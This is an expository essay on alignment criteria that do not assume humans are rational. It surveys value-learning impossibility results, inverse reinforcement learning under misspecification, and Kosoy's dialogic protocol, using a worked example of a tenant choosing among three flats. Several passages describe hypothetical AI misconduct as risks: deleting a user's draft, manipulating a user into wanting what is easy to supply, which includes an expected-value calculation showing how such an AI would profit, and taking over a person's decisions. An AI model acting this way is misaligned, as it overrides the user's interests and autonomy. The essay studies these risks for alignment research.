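# Defining AI alignment without assuming that humans are rational

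## What an alignment criterion is and where assumptions about the human enter

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act in accordance with people's preferences, values or intentions. An alignment criterion defines exactly which AI behaviour counts as aligned with a given person, whether or not anyone could compute that behaviour. Most criteria assume that the person has consistent preferences, and count an AI as aligned to the degree that it satisfies them. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reports that the vast majority of technical approaches in its sample of papers implement some form of utility maximisation, which is the mathematical version of that assumption.

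People often lack consistent preferences. They answer the same question differently on different days, and they sometimes choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. An agnostic alignment criterion assumes little or nothing about a person's consistency or rationality. Those that assume the least require only that the person can answer questions. It is an open question how little a criterion can assume about the human and still be an alignment criterion.

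### Defining aligned behaviour and training for it

Defining what an AI ought to do for a person is a separate problem from building a system that does it. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah calls the first the specification problem and allows its solutions to be hopelessly impractical. They may use infinite computing power and arbitrarily many queries to a human. A query can mean placing the person in a simulated world, with false memories of her life so far, and watching what she does. Given these resources, the definition has to determine what the AI would do.

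This allowance of unlimited computation and data sets aside many practical problems. A real system might act on its estimate of a person's values before the estimate has settled, or meet situations unlike any in its training data. Shah ignores such problems on purpose, because if a criterion fails even with unlimited computation and data, more of either will not fix it. He still prefers definitions that look as if they might one day run efficiently. A criterion that passes this test can still be useless to an engineer.

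Shah's candidate is ambitious value learning, in which the AI infers from human behaviour an explicit measure of what the person cares about and then maximises it. He contrasts this with imitation, which at best matches human performance. To do better than the person, the AI has to know where she goes wrong, which requires assumptions about her. A commenter on the essay suggests that the AI first learn how the person wants her life to go, and then rely only on what she does in lives of that kind. Shah replies that this still contains a model of human mistakes, in which anything people do may be an error except what they say about how they want their lives to go. The commenter answers that he is almost certainly wrong about that too.

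Both are arguing over a normative assumption, which specifies which parts of a person's behaviour or speech count as evidence of her values and which count as error. A criterion can contain a normative assumption that nobody has written down.

### Utility, reward, policy and regret

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, such that a consistent agent prefers the option with the higher expected number. A reward function is its counterpart in reinforcement learning, where a machine learning system learns by trial and error. It assigns a number to each state or action, and the value of a course of events is the sum of those numbers over time. This restricts what a reward function can express. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that such a function cannot easily express the wish to keep a promise, because the value of the present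 act depends on something said earlier, which the description of the present state may omit.

A policy is a full description of what an agent would do, or answer, in every situation. According to *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an observer who knew a person's policy perfectly would learn nothing more by observing her, unless the structure of her brain held further clues. *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* states that nobody can learn an agent's preferences from its behaviour without assumptions about its rationality, so even perfect knowledge of a person's policy is not enough to infer her values.

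Regret is how far an agent's result falls short of the best available result, and it is defined only relative to a stated standard. If a tenant's utilities for three flats are 10, 7 and 2, an AI that rents her the second flat when all three are free has a regret of 3. If someone else has already taken the first flat, the same act has a regret of zero.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the classical conditions for a person to have a utility function. Completeness requires that for any two options, she finds at least one of them at least as good as the other. Transitivity requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. For a finite set of options, she meets both conditions exactly when a utility function can reproduce her ranking by assigning a number to each option.

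Such numbers give only an order, and an AI that has to weigh risks needs to know how much she prefers one thing to another. Independence helps fill this gap. It requires that if B is at least as good as A, then a lottery with some chance of B and otherwise C is at least as good as the same lottery with A in place of B. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that a person satisfies completeness, transitivity, independence and a technical condition called continuity if and only if some utility function represents her as maximising expected utility. We can measure this utility by finding the gamble she would swap for a sure thing. If a tenant is indifferent between the middle flat for certain and a 3/4 chance of the best flat (otherwise the worst), the middle flat is three quarters of the way up her scale from worst to best. Only the zero point and the unit of the scale are arbitrary.

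The usual argument that preferences should be transitive is the money pump. Someone who has B, and who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, will pay a little to swap B for A, then A for C, then C for B. She ends up with B again and less money. Completeness has weaker support. Many philosophers hold that rationality constrains the judgements a person makes but does not require her to have a judgement about everything.

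All three conditions fail for actual people. The Allais paradox is the standard example of people violating independence. Many people prefer 2,400 dollars for certain to a draw from 100 tickets of which 33 pay 2,500 dollars, 66 pay 2,400 and one pays nothing. Many of the same people prefer 33 tickets in 100 paying 2,500 dollars to 34 in 100 paying 2,400. The first choice requires 0.34·u(2400) to be greater than 0.33·u(2500) + 0.01·u(0), and the second requires it to be smaller, so no utility function allows both. For completeness, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people neither prefer one option nor find the two equally good. Transitivity can fail when a different feature stands out in each comparison, such as speed between one pair of cars and safety between the next. According to *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025), empirical studies often find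 people violating the axioms that are widely accepted as statements of rational behaviour.

### Ana and the three flats

Suppose Ana wants an AI to rent one of three flats for her, A, B or C. When she is asked many times to choose between two of them, she picks A over B in 70% of cases, B over C in 60% and C over A in 80%. Perhaps she thinks about rent when comparing A with B, the journey to work when comparing B with C, and daylight when comparing C with A, or her choices may have no such explanation.

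No utility function fits these majorities. Her first two require u(A) > u(B) and u(B) > u(C), which together imply u(A) > u(C), but her third requires u(C) > u(A).

Boltzmann rationality, the most common model in AI alignment of a person who has a utility function but makes random slips, cannot explain Ana's choices. In this model, the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β·u), where u is the expected utility of the choice and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The odds of choosing A over B are then exp(β·(u(A) − u(B))), and likewise for the other pairs. When the three odds around the circle are multiplied, the utilities cancel, so the product must be 1. Ana's odds are 7 to 3, 3 to 2 and 4 to 1, and their product is 14.

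A looser reply is that Ana may have a new but perfectly consistent ranking of the flats each day. Any single ranking can agree with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". So the three percentages cannot add up to more than 200, whatever her mixture of rankings, as long as the mixture is the same for every question. Hers add up to 210, though a real survey would need many repetitions to establish such a small margin. If she had answered 60% each time, changing rankings could have explained her answers.

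We can always remove the circle by treating "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C" as different options, so that no option appears twice. The philosopher John Broome defends something like this for cases where the context really changes what the person is choosing. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, if we may redescribe options freely, any behaviour counts as consistent and nobody can violate expected utility theory. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the same point about inference. With no limits on the shape of a utility function, one that assigns 1 to exactly what the person did, and presumably 0 to everything else, explains her behaviour perfectly but doesn't help an AI with Ana's lease.

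### What "agnostic" means

The word "agnostic" comes from machine learning theory. In the classical model, a learner sees labelled examples, such as pictures marked "cat" or "not cat", and looks for a rule that predicts the labels. The model assumes that a true rule produced the labels and that it belongs to a class fixed in advance. In *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning*, Kearns, Schapire and Sellie (1994) set out to make virtually no assumptions about the true rule. Since nearness to that rule "may be impossible or undefined", they measured the learner against the best rule in a set called the touchstone class.

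*Agnostic Learning* (Kanade, 2017) gives the usual definition. With high probability, the learner must output a rule h with err(h) ≤ opt + ε, where opt is the lowest error rate of any rule in the class and ε is any small margin one chooses. If the class contains a perfect rule, opt is zero and this becomes the classical guarantee. If not, the learner can still be required to do nearly as well as the best rule available. The gap between err(h) and opt is a regret in the sense above. Dropping the assumption that the class contains a perfect rule means that more data is needed. The number of examples grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, so a margin of one percentage point takes on the order of 10,000 examples where 100 might have been enough. An alignment criterion may use unlimited queries, so the extra data is not a problem when defining one.

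Much of alignment theory is still in the position of the classical learner. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a standard assistance game in which a human and a robot share one utility function. Only the human knows this function, and the robot has to learn it from her behaviour. The robot's uncertainty about which function is hers is supposed to keep it cautious, but it takes for granted that she has one. Faced with Ana, it would assign probability only to false hypotheses, and would grow more confident in some of them as it gathered data.

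We could drop the assumption by no longer asking which utility function is Ana's and instead judging the AI against some other standard. One option, taken directly from learning theory, is to use the six possible rankings of the flats as the touchstone class. If all three pairs come up equally often, the ranking C, A, B predicts her choices best, with an error rate of about 37%. A predictor that allowed cyclic preferences would reduce the error rate to 30%.

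But the agnostic learner gives up only the assumption of a true rule, and still relies on labels and a measure of how bad each wrong prediction is. For Ana, the only labels available are her choices. An AI that predicts them perfectly reproduces her mistakes along with her wishes, and it still has no reason to think that C is the right flat to rent, rather than just the flat ranked first by the least bad summary. The AI can also influence her choices. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a definition of alignment based solely on satisfying expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects a person's agency from one that shapes what she comes to want. For example, Ana would be much easier to satisfy if the AI talked her out of caring about daylight. So an agnostic criterion needs a standard that is neither a true utility function nor simply whatever she chooses.

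### Fewer assumptions, less to define "right" with

Any assumption about Ana may be false, but dropping assumptions leaves less to define "right" with. If she has a true ranking and makes random slips, "right" is easy to define as the flat at the top of that ranking, but her answers are inconsistent with the usual versions of this assumption. If she has a true ranking but her errors are systematic, meaning that repetition and averaging do not remove them, her answers are compatible with any of the three flats being best. Choosing among the flats then requires a normative assumption about which answers are mistaken.

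Shah defends the true utility function in a way that seems to avoid these problems. His procedure is to rank every possible sequence of actions, pick the best, and find a utility function for which that sequence is optimal. Such a function exists as long as an ordering exists, however contradictory the person's behaviour. This is correct, as I think most readers would agree, but it moves the difficulty to the ranking without reducing it. A commenter objects that "best" is a normative term that nobody knows how to define in other terms, and that anyone doing the ranking would always worry about getting it wrong by a standard they cannot properly describe. Shah agrees that he is speaking normatively. His reply establishes that a best outcome can exist even if the person's behaviour is inconsistent, but it gives the AI no way to find out which outcome that is.

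One can go further and doubt that there is a fact about what Ana wants. In *Humans aren't agents - what then for value learning?*, Charlie Steiner compares people to a thermostat. The thermostat acts as if it wanted the whole house warm until someone blocks the vents to the upper floor, and then it acts as if it wanted only the ground floor warm. He thinks neither description is the true one, and that what humans want likewise depends on the setting and on how detailed a model one uses. A commenter replies that people, unlike thermostats, can introspect on their desires. That seems right, but Steiner answers that introspection is good at producing words and much less good at producing a utility function.

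At the far end, one might keep only the record of what Ana says and does, with no theory of her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider representing a person's preferences as just a list of comparisons, which may have gaps. Such a list doesn't make her seem more consistent than she is, but it offers little or no guidance on choices it doesn't include. If a fourth flat comes on the market, Ana's three percentages will still be accurate, but the AI can't use them to decide whether to look at it.

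## Inferring values from behaviour with no assumption about rationality

An AI that has to go beyond the record of Ana's choices could look for the values behind them. Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, attempts this by observing what someone does and inferring a reward function that would explain it. Most such algorithms assume that the person acts optimally or is noisily rational, as in the Boltzmann model. Neither assumption fits Ana. One might hope that, with enough data, the AI could learn both how rational she is and what she wants, without either assumption.

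*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behavioural data alone can never determine a person's values without an assumption about their rationality. It also argues that preferring simple explanations doesn't help.

### Planners and compatible pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R, with values between −1 and 1, and a planner p. The planner maps her reward function to her policy, so it contains all her skill, biases and errors. If π is her actual policy, a pair (p, R) is compatible with π when p(R) = π, meaning that someone with that reward function and planner would do exactly what she does. The AI has to find the right pair. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that it knows π completely from the start, so that scarce data isn't part of the problem.

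Every reward function R belongs to some compatible pair, because we can combine R with a planner that ignores its input and always returns π. This ambiguity is worse than the ones already familiar in inverse reinforcement learning. We cannot infer the zero point or the unit of a reward function from behaviour, but this is harmless because neither affects which behaviour is best. Other ambiguities disappear if the AI watches an optimal agent in enough different environments. The ambiguity about R remains even when the AI knows what the person would do in every situation.

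The model uses policies without randomness, so let Ana's policy be her majority choices: A from A and B, B from B and C, C from C and A. Suppose she also takes C when all three flats are available. At least three explanations fit her perfectly:

- She is a perfect maximiser. Her reward is 1 for whatever she picks in each situation and 0 for everything else, and she always takes the action with the highest reward.
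- She is a perfect minimiser. Her reward is −1 for whatever she picks and 0 for everything else, and she always takes the action with the lowest reward.
- She is indifferent. Her reward is 0 for everything, and her planner produces these choices regardless of reward.

An AI that had to rent one of the three flats would choose C under the first explanation and A or B under the second. Under the third, it could choose any of them. A friend of Ana's might say that she likes C best, then A, then B, but gives her commute too much weight when she compares B with C. This explanation also fits her behaviour, and it is the kind we want the AI to find.

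The AI also can't avoid the risk of high regret, which is the gap between the reward it could have got and the reward it gets. Armstrong and Mindermann point out, using a theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017, that whatever the AI does, its regret under some reward function will be at least half of the largest possible. Suppose it picks a flat at random. If Ana's reward is 1 for flat A and −1 for each of the other two, the AI gets −1/3 on average when it could have got 1. Its regret is 4/3, and the largest possible is 2.

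### Why the simplest explanation is not the intended one

Results like this often matter little in practice. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, but scientists still make predictions because they prefer simple curves. Preferring simple explanations might also work here if the friend's explanation were simpler than the alternatives.

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing being measured. Their argument has five steps, and they prove the first four for any programming language in which a few basic operations take little code.

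1. Every compatible pair contains the policy. A program that outputs (p, R) needs only one more instruction, "apply p to R", to output π. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than π.
2. Conversely, a program that outputs π needs only a few more instructions to output any of the three explanations in the list above. For the maximiser, the instructions are to give 1 to whatever π does, 0 to everything else, and pick the highest.
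3. All three are therefore within a small constant of the simplest compatible pair there is.
4. Any pair has a reversed twin of about the same complexity. Let −p be the planner that does with each reward function what p does with its negative. Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, and the program has grown by two minus signs. The twin of the friend's explanation is that Ana likes B best and C least, and gets nearly everything wrong.
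5. The intended pair is more complex than the three in the list, because it contains information that π does not. It has to specify how far each of Ana's choices falls short of the best one. For the maximiser that shortfall is zero everywhere, which takes almost no space to write down.

A preference for simplicity usually means that each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's prior probability. If describing Ana's biases takes 100 bits beyond her policy, the AI will consider the friend's explanation about 2¹⁰⁰ times less likely than the explanation that she wants nothing. More data cannot change this ratio, since both explanations predict everything she does.

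### How much the complexity argument proves

Armstrong and Mindermann label the fifth step a conjecture. They call a pair reasonable if it agrees with human judgements about rationality. They can't define this formally, and they say that a formal definition would probably solve the whole problem. Their evidence for the conjecture is that those judgements are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human planning would have to include the size of this bias for each person and each kind of goods.

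The judgements also vary in ways that a policy alone doesn't determine. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently. People disagree about which answers to the Allais problem are rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. The order of the questions affects what people say about their own values. This variation shows that picking one account over another takes extra information, but not how many bits, and the conjecture depends on that number.

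The first four steps also require a reasonable programming language, meaning one that can express operations such as "take the highest" and "reverse the sign" briefly. It is hard to dispute that ordinary languages meet this condition, since "take the highest" is a short loop and "take the lowest" is the same loop with one symbol changed. Someone could design a language in which the intended pair is the single character 0 and every other pair takes a million characters, but they would already have to know the intended pair.

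Even if the conjecture is false and the friend's explanation is as simple as any other, its reversed twin is about as simple. An AI guided by simplicity alone would then have no good reason to think that Ana likes flat C rather than loathes it. The two programs might differ by a few bits, which can make one much more probable than the other, but which one is favoured would depend on an arbitrary choice of notation. The proven part of the argument is therefore enough to rule out simplicity as the only assumption.

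Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. A measure that also counts running time seems to penalise the maximiser, since a program looking for the highest reward has to run π once for each available action. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that a planner could recognise a reward function of this form and run π just once, and that the indifferent explanation doesn't have this problem anyway. Others have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, but one can meet that requirement by treating Ana as indifferent in some situations and as a maximiser in all the others.

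A better reply is that a policy includes everything Ana would say, so the program could contain a short instruction to read her values off her answers to certain questions. Perhaps a sensible pair then needs few extra bits. The paper responds that her answers depend on how she is asked. In any case, trusting these answers over her choices of flats is itself a normative assumption. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a different solution, a measure of agency that favours goals that few other policies would serve equally well. This also requires an assumption beyond simplicity, that behaviour is good at achieving its aims.

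### Normative assumptions and evidence from inside the head

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs normative assumptions that it cannot learn from observation. Noisy rationality is one such assumption, but they think it is too strong because it doesn't allow for biases. They hope to find weaker assumptions by studying people. Humans routinely judge each other's preferences and mistakes, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to humans as much as to machines, people must share some assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour alone, and an AI could start from the same ones.

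Their worked example of another approach, examining how a person reaches a decision, is a poker game between Alice and Bob. Alice holds a full house that only one pair of cards could beat, and Bob has been playing as confidently as if he had that pair. Alice calls instead of folding. She may want money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win a big pot, and have judged from his manner that he will. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, but both are consistent with her decision to call.

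The paper then gives two short programs that Alice might be running. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. If we could read her program, we could tell what she wants, even though her call alone doesn't reveal it.

This only works if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" in the program is her estimate of winning. A brain has no labels, so we would have to work out what its internal states represent, which is an old philosophical problem called symbol grounding. Evidence about the brain is still useful because it can distinguish people who behave identically. But the indifferent explanation remains compatible with Ana's behaviour however much we know about her neurons. To reject it, we need a rule such as "her reward is whatever quantity her decision process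 selects actions to increase", which is a normative assumption about brains.

Even with the right reward function, the criterion has a gap, because an AI can change what a person does. Suppose an AI is 95% sure of Ana's real values, and the best honest outcome is worth 6 by those values. It gives the other 5% to the hypothesis that she values whatever it talks her into wanting. If it talks her into wanting something easy to supply, the result might be worth 20 on the unlikely hypothesis and 5.5 on the likely one. The average is 0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 5.5, or about 6.2, so the AI manipulates her. Armstrong and Mindermann add that if she is not fully rational, the AI has a reason to take over her decisions even when it has no doubt about her values. Their model has no term for her interest in deciding for herself.

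### Learning the biases from data

An assumption weaker than noisy rationality might be enough to infer people's values from their behaviour. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) tests two such assumptions. It begins with a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline. An AI that wrongly assumes the student overvalues immediate pleasures may infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

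They instead trained a neural network to imitate the planner. To get around the impossibility result, they assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the AI knows the true reward function for some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal. In the second case, they first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner and then let it adjust to the data.

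The experiments used simulated demonstrators moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried positive or negative rewards. Six demonstrators always took the action that seemed best to them. One planned perfectly, two discounted the future inconsistently, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident and one was underconfident. Six more planned in the same ways but made random slips. Each method received 8,000 demonstrations, and when some rewards were known, they were known for 7,000 of these. The score is the reward an optimal planner earns by pursuing the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum.

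| How the AI modelled the planner | Average over all 12 | Perfect planner | Perfect planner with random slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
| Assumed noisily rational | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| Learned, some rewards known | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| Learned, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
| Learned, with neither assumption | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

Learning the planner did better on average than assuming a fixed one. But all the methods in the table use a neural network that plans only approximately, which lowers their scores. With an exact planner that assumed near-optimal behaviour, the score for the perfect demonstrator rose to 98.1. The exact planner also beat both learned ones on all five biased demonstrators that made no random slips, although its assumption was false for each of them. Shah and colleagues suggest that the optimality assumption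 scores well on such demonstrators because, on these grids, it is enough to find the best square and stay there, and a biased demonstrator who eventually gets there reveals where it is. So the experiment is a fairly mild test of the damage that bias can do.

The last row of the table illustrates the theorem. Without known rewards or a near-optimal planner to start from, the method inferred reward functions that were almost worthless, but it predicted what demonstrators would do on new grids with the walls moved better than the other methods did. When the demonstrator was a perfect planner, it predicted 72.4% of actions correctly, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from a perfect planner. Choosing a method by its predictive accuracy would therefore have selected the worst reward function. Training had found a planner and a reward function that together reproduced the behaviour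 well, and nothing in the data favoured the true reward function.

### How wrong the assumed planner may be

Any assumed planner will be somewhat wrong about a real person, so it matters how fast the errors grow. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) studies this for an AI with unlimited data. The AI assumes one planner, the person has another, and the AI finds a reward function that would produce her behaviour under the assumed planner. The paper examines when that reward function is guaranteed to be as good as her own.

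Whether the assumption of noisy rationality is good enough depends on what the AI uses it for. If the AI only has to identify the best policy, the assumption works whenever a person takes every action some of the time and the best actions most often. A person choosing between two flats could pick the worse one 49% of the time, and the AI could still identify the better one. The guarantee fails if the person makes a systematic error, so that a worse action is the most frequent one. Suppose Ana usually picks flat A over B, B over C, and C over A. If she has any ranking of the flats, at least one of these usual choices is a systematic error.

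An AI may also need to rank the policies below the best one, for instance because someone else has taken the best flat. If it uses the Boltzmann model, its ranking will still be right when it has the wrong value for β, the person's reliability, but any other mistake in the model can make the ranking wrong. If it assumes that the person is perfectly optimal, any mistake in that assumption can make it wrong even about which policy is best.

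None of the standard models is robust to an error in the discount rate, the factor by which a person values a reward less for each step she has to wait. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the distance between reward functions as 0 when they rank all policies alike and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. They proved that however small the error in the discount rate, the inferred reward function can be at least 0.5 away from the true one, which they consider very large. The same holds for a small error about how actions affect the world. For this measure, the result disproves their 2022 presumption that a slightly wrong discount rate would lead to a slightly wrong reward function.

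A numerical example shows why. Suppose Ana's discount factor is 0.99 but the AI believes it is 0.98. Give each state an arbitrary number Φ, and add 0.98·Φ(next state) − Φ(present state) to the reward at every step. By the AI's calculation, these additions cancel along any course of events, apart from a fixed amount at the start, so they cannot affect her behaviour and the AI cannot use her behaviour to rule them out. With Ana's actual factor of 0.99, a remainder of −0.01·Φ(next state) is left at each step. If Φ is 10,000 for some state, the AI may have inferred a reward function that in effect subtracts 100 from Ana's reward every time she enters it.

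Another theorem in the 2024 paper states that if the assumed planner is continuous, as the Boltzmann model is, the inferred reward function can be at a distance of 1 or more from the true one, however small the errors in the observed policy are. Suppose Ana picks C over A 50.1% of the time. An error of 0.2 percentage points turns this into 49.9%, and the AI infers the opposite preference. Ana may still care a great deal about which flat she gets, because the percentage in the Boltzmann model depends only on β multiplied by the difference in utility. If β is small enough, she chooses almost at random even when the difference in utility is large.

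All of these theorems show that correct inference isn't guaranteed, not that it usually fails. An algorithm that favoured small rewards, for example, would be unlikely to add 10,000 to anything. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible reward functions might remove some of the bad cases, provided that the true reward function is still among those left. They also suggest defining robustness probabilistically. The guarantee matters more for an alignment criterion than for an engineer, because a criterion has to determine the right behaviour without relying on what a particular algorithm tends to do.

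### A person who is still learning

One can also assume that people's choices improve as they learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who doesn't yet know what she likes, such as a viewer trying different kinds of films. She experiences the reward of each choice after making it, while the AI sees only the choices and tries to infer the rewards. The work is purely theoretical and covers two versions of the problem, with different assumptions about how she learns.

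In the first version, she is a no-regret learner, meaning that her average regret per choice approaches zero as she makes more choices. The AI can then do nearly as well as she does by copying her previous choice. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, its total regret exceeds hers by at most 1. But the AI can learn only which option is best. If she takes flat C every time, she may get nothing from A and B, or she may like all three equally. She has no regret in either case, so however long the AI watches, the reward function it guesses will be far from at least one of these possibilities. If flat C becomes unavailable, the AI has no basis for choosing between A and B.

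In the second version, her estimates of the rewards approach the truth, but she keeps choosing noisily, as in the Boltzmann model, so her less frequent choices also carry information. Suppose she takes C 60% of the time, A 30% and B 10%, and β is 1. The AI takes the logarithm of each frequency and subtracts the average of the three logarithms, which gives rewards of about 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96. With a β of 2, the same frequencies would give half these values. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if her own total error grows with the square root of the number of choices, the AI's total error grows only slightly faster. Its average error therefore shrinks to zero, though the bound is weak for options she rarely takes.

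A person who keeps making mistakes can reveal more than one who stops. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a similar case. A rational person avoids a hole whatever rewards lie beyond it, so her path reveals nothing about those rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so her path shows the AI where that reward is. In both cases, the AI can learn from the mistakes only because it knows what kind they are.

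The assumption that a person learns is also strong, because it requires a true reward function whose value she finds out each time she acts. If Ana's percentages never change, she is not a no-regret learner unless she is indifferent. If her true ranking is C, A, B, for example, she chooses wrongly in 20% of comparisons between C and A, 30% between A and B, and 60% between B and C, so her regret grows in proportion to the number of choices. Her odds of 14 to 1 around the circle also rule out that she is settling into Boltzmann choice over the three flats. The Boltzmann version fits her only if the reward for a flat may depend on which other flat is available. The AI then recovers a separate pair of rewards for each comparison, and still cannot tell which of the three flats to rent.

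## A criterion for a rational user who can explain what she wants

An AI that cannot tell from Ana's choices which flat to rent could ask her what she wants and why. This works only if she has a consistent answer, and Vanessa Kosoy thinks that alignment theory should assume that Ana does. Kosoy is trying to build a general mathematical theory of agents. In an interview with Will Petillo, she described an agent as a system that has goals, learns sophisticated models of the world and uses them to make long-term plans for reaching those goals. She wants the theory to cover people as well as machines, partly so that it can describe how an AI would learn a person's values.

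### The user's utility and the user's beliefs

Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, counts an AI as aligned to the degree that it maximises the user's expected utility, calculated from her own beliefs. If U is her utility function and B is the probabilities she gives to the ways the world might be, the AI should follow the policy π with the highest E_B[U | π]. Kosoy argues for this by considering a user who is deciding which AI to switch on. If she is rational, she will choose the AI from which she expects the most utility. She can only judge this using her own beliefs, so she will choose the AI that best meets the criterion.

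B fixes only the beliefs the AI starts with. The AI can then collect evidence that the user doesn't have, so it isn't limited to what she knows. Suppose a tenant can choose a safe flat worth 7 to her or a risky one worth 10 if the landlord is honest and 0 if he isn't, and she is 80% sure that he is honest. By her beliefs the risky flat is worth 8, so she would take it. An AI that starts from the same 80% but can look up the landlord's record will take the risky flat if he is honest and the safe one if he isn't. She should expect this to be worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7 = 9.4. An AI that shares her utilities but is only 50% sure that the landlord is honest, and can't look anything up, would take the safe flat, which by her beliefs is worth 1 less than the risky one.

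Here the wrong starting belief does little harm. Kosoy is more worried about an AI that comes to believe it is living in a simulation, on grounds the user would never accept, and acts on this belief with catastrophic results for the user. Such an AI could have exactly the right utility function. Kosoy therefore splits alignment into an axiological part, which concerns U, and an epistemic part, which concerns B.

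Evidence usually corrects a bad starting belief, but it comes too late if the first mistake can't be undone. Suppose one of two contracts gives Ana a home and the other loses her savings, and nobody can check which is which. Learning theorists usually want an algorithm whose average regret shrinks whichever world is real. No algorithm can guarantee that here, because whichever contract it picks could lose her savings, and she can't try again.

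A subjective regret bound asks for something achievable. It compares the AI with the policy that is best by the user's beliefs:

subjective regret = max over π of E_B[U | π] − E_B[U | the AI's policy]

The bound requires this quantity to approach zero as the AI plans further and further ahead, which gives it time to learn what U and B are. In Ana's case, the home counts as 1 and the loss as 0. If she is 90% sure that the left-hand contract is the good one, signing it has a subjective regret of 0 and signing the other has one of 0.8. These values are the same even if the left-hand contract is in fact the bad one.

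Kosoy argues that the user's limited intelligence need not limit the AI's, because her beliefs can refer to calculations she can't do. For example, Ana may believe that the best flat is the one with the shortest average journey under next year's timetable. If the AI works out which flat that is, it is still acting on her beliefs.

### Learning both by asking

Before the 2023 article, Kosoy designed a protocol for achieving such a bound, Dialogic Reinforcement Learning. The AI learns U and B by putting questions to the user in a formal language. The language describes the world as the AI sees it, including its own observations and actions, the user's rewards, and "corruption", which covers any process that manipulates her or makes her answers unreliable. It also describes the dialogue itself. Nobody could understand complicated questions in such a language unaided, so a round goes roughly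 like this:

1. The AI chooses a formal question, such as the probability of some statement or the expected value of some quantity.
2. It adds an annotation in ordinary language, which explains the question and tries to convince the user that the explanation is faithful.
3. It also writes a text that tries to refute the annotation, so that she hears the case against it.
4. She accepts, rejects or grades the annotation. If she accepts it and knows the answer, she gives it.
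5. The AI updates its model of her. It can also use the terms they now share to define more complex ones.

A user's answer can reflect both her values and her beliefs. Suppose a tenant says she expects a year in flat C to be worth 6 to her. She adds that there is a 50% chance of a building site opening next door, and that the year would be worth only 2 if it did. The AI can work out that a year there without the building site is worth 10 to her, since 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6. If it later learns that the site has no planning permission, it can raise its estimate of the flat's value to her without asking again.

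Questions can also do harm, because an AI that searched for the question it judged to have the best consequences might find one that manipulates the user. To reduce this risk, the protocol uses quantilisation, in which the AI picks at random from the top fraction of its options instead of taking the best. Kosoy assumes that a useful question takes much less searching to find than a manipulative one. If one ordinary question in a million is manipulative, and the AI draws from the best 1% of ordinary questions, the chance of drawing a manipulative one is at most 1 in 10,000. The risk is small for one question but could be substantial over 10,000. Kosoy expects the AI to learn what corrupts the user and steer further away from it as the dialogue goes on, so the early questions are presumably the most dangerous. For its other actions, the AI similarly starts from a baseline, such as doing nothing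 or imitating a human, and departs from it only as it learns what is safe.

The protocol makes fairly weak assumptions about how well the user answers. If she can't answer some questions, one can either assume the rest are enough or weaken the bound so that it compares the AI with an agent who knows only the answers she can give. If she changes her mind, the AI treats the later answer as correct. If she contradicts herself, it explains the contradiction and asks her to resolve it. Before any irreversible step, it tells her what would follow from each possible answer and asks her to commit to one. It asks as late as it safely can, so that she has time to think. If she changes her mind after that, the AI recovers as well as it can from what it has already done.

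In another variant, the AI assigns a small probability to the hypothesis that all its designers' assumptions are wrong and that shutting down is far better than anything else. If it predicts that an uncorrupted user would at some point confirm this hypothesis, it shuts down. This would protect the user against some errors in how the protocol models her, provided that she notices them before they cause harm.

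The AI would point out to Ana that her preferences run in a circle and ask her to think again. She can break the circle by giving up any one of the three preferences. If she gives up A over B, her ranking becomes B, C, A. If she gives up B over C, it becomes C, A, B, and if she gives up C over A, it becomes A, B, C. Each flat comes first in one of these rankings, so the AI's choice of which answer to question first could easily determine where she lives. The protocol forbids manipulation, but someone has to make a normative assumption about which influences count as manipulation and which as helpful explanation.

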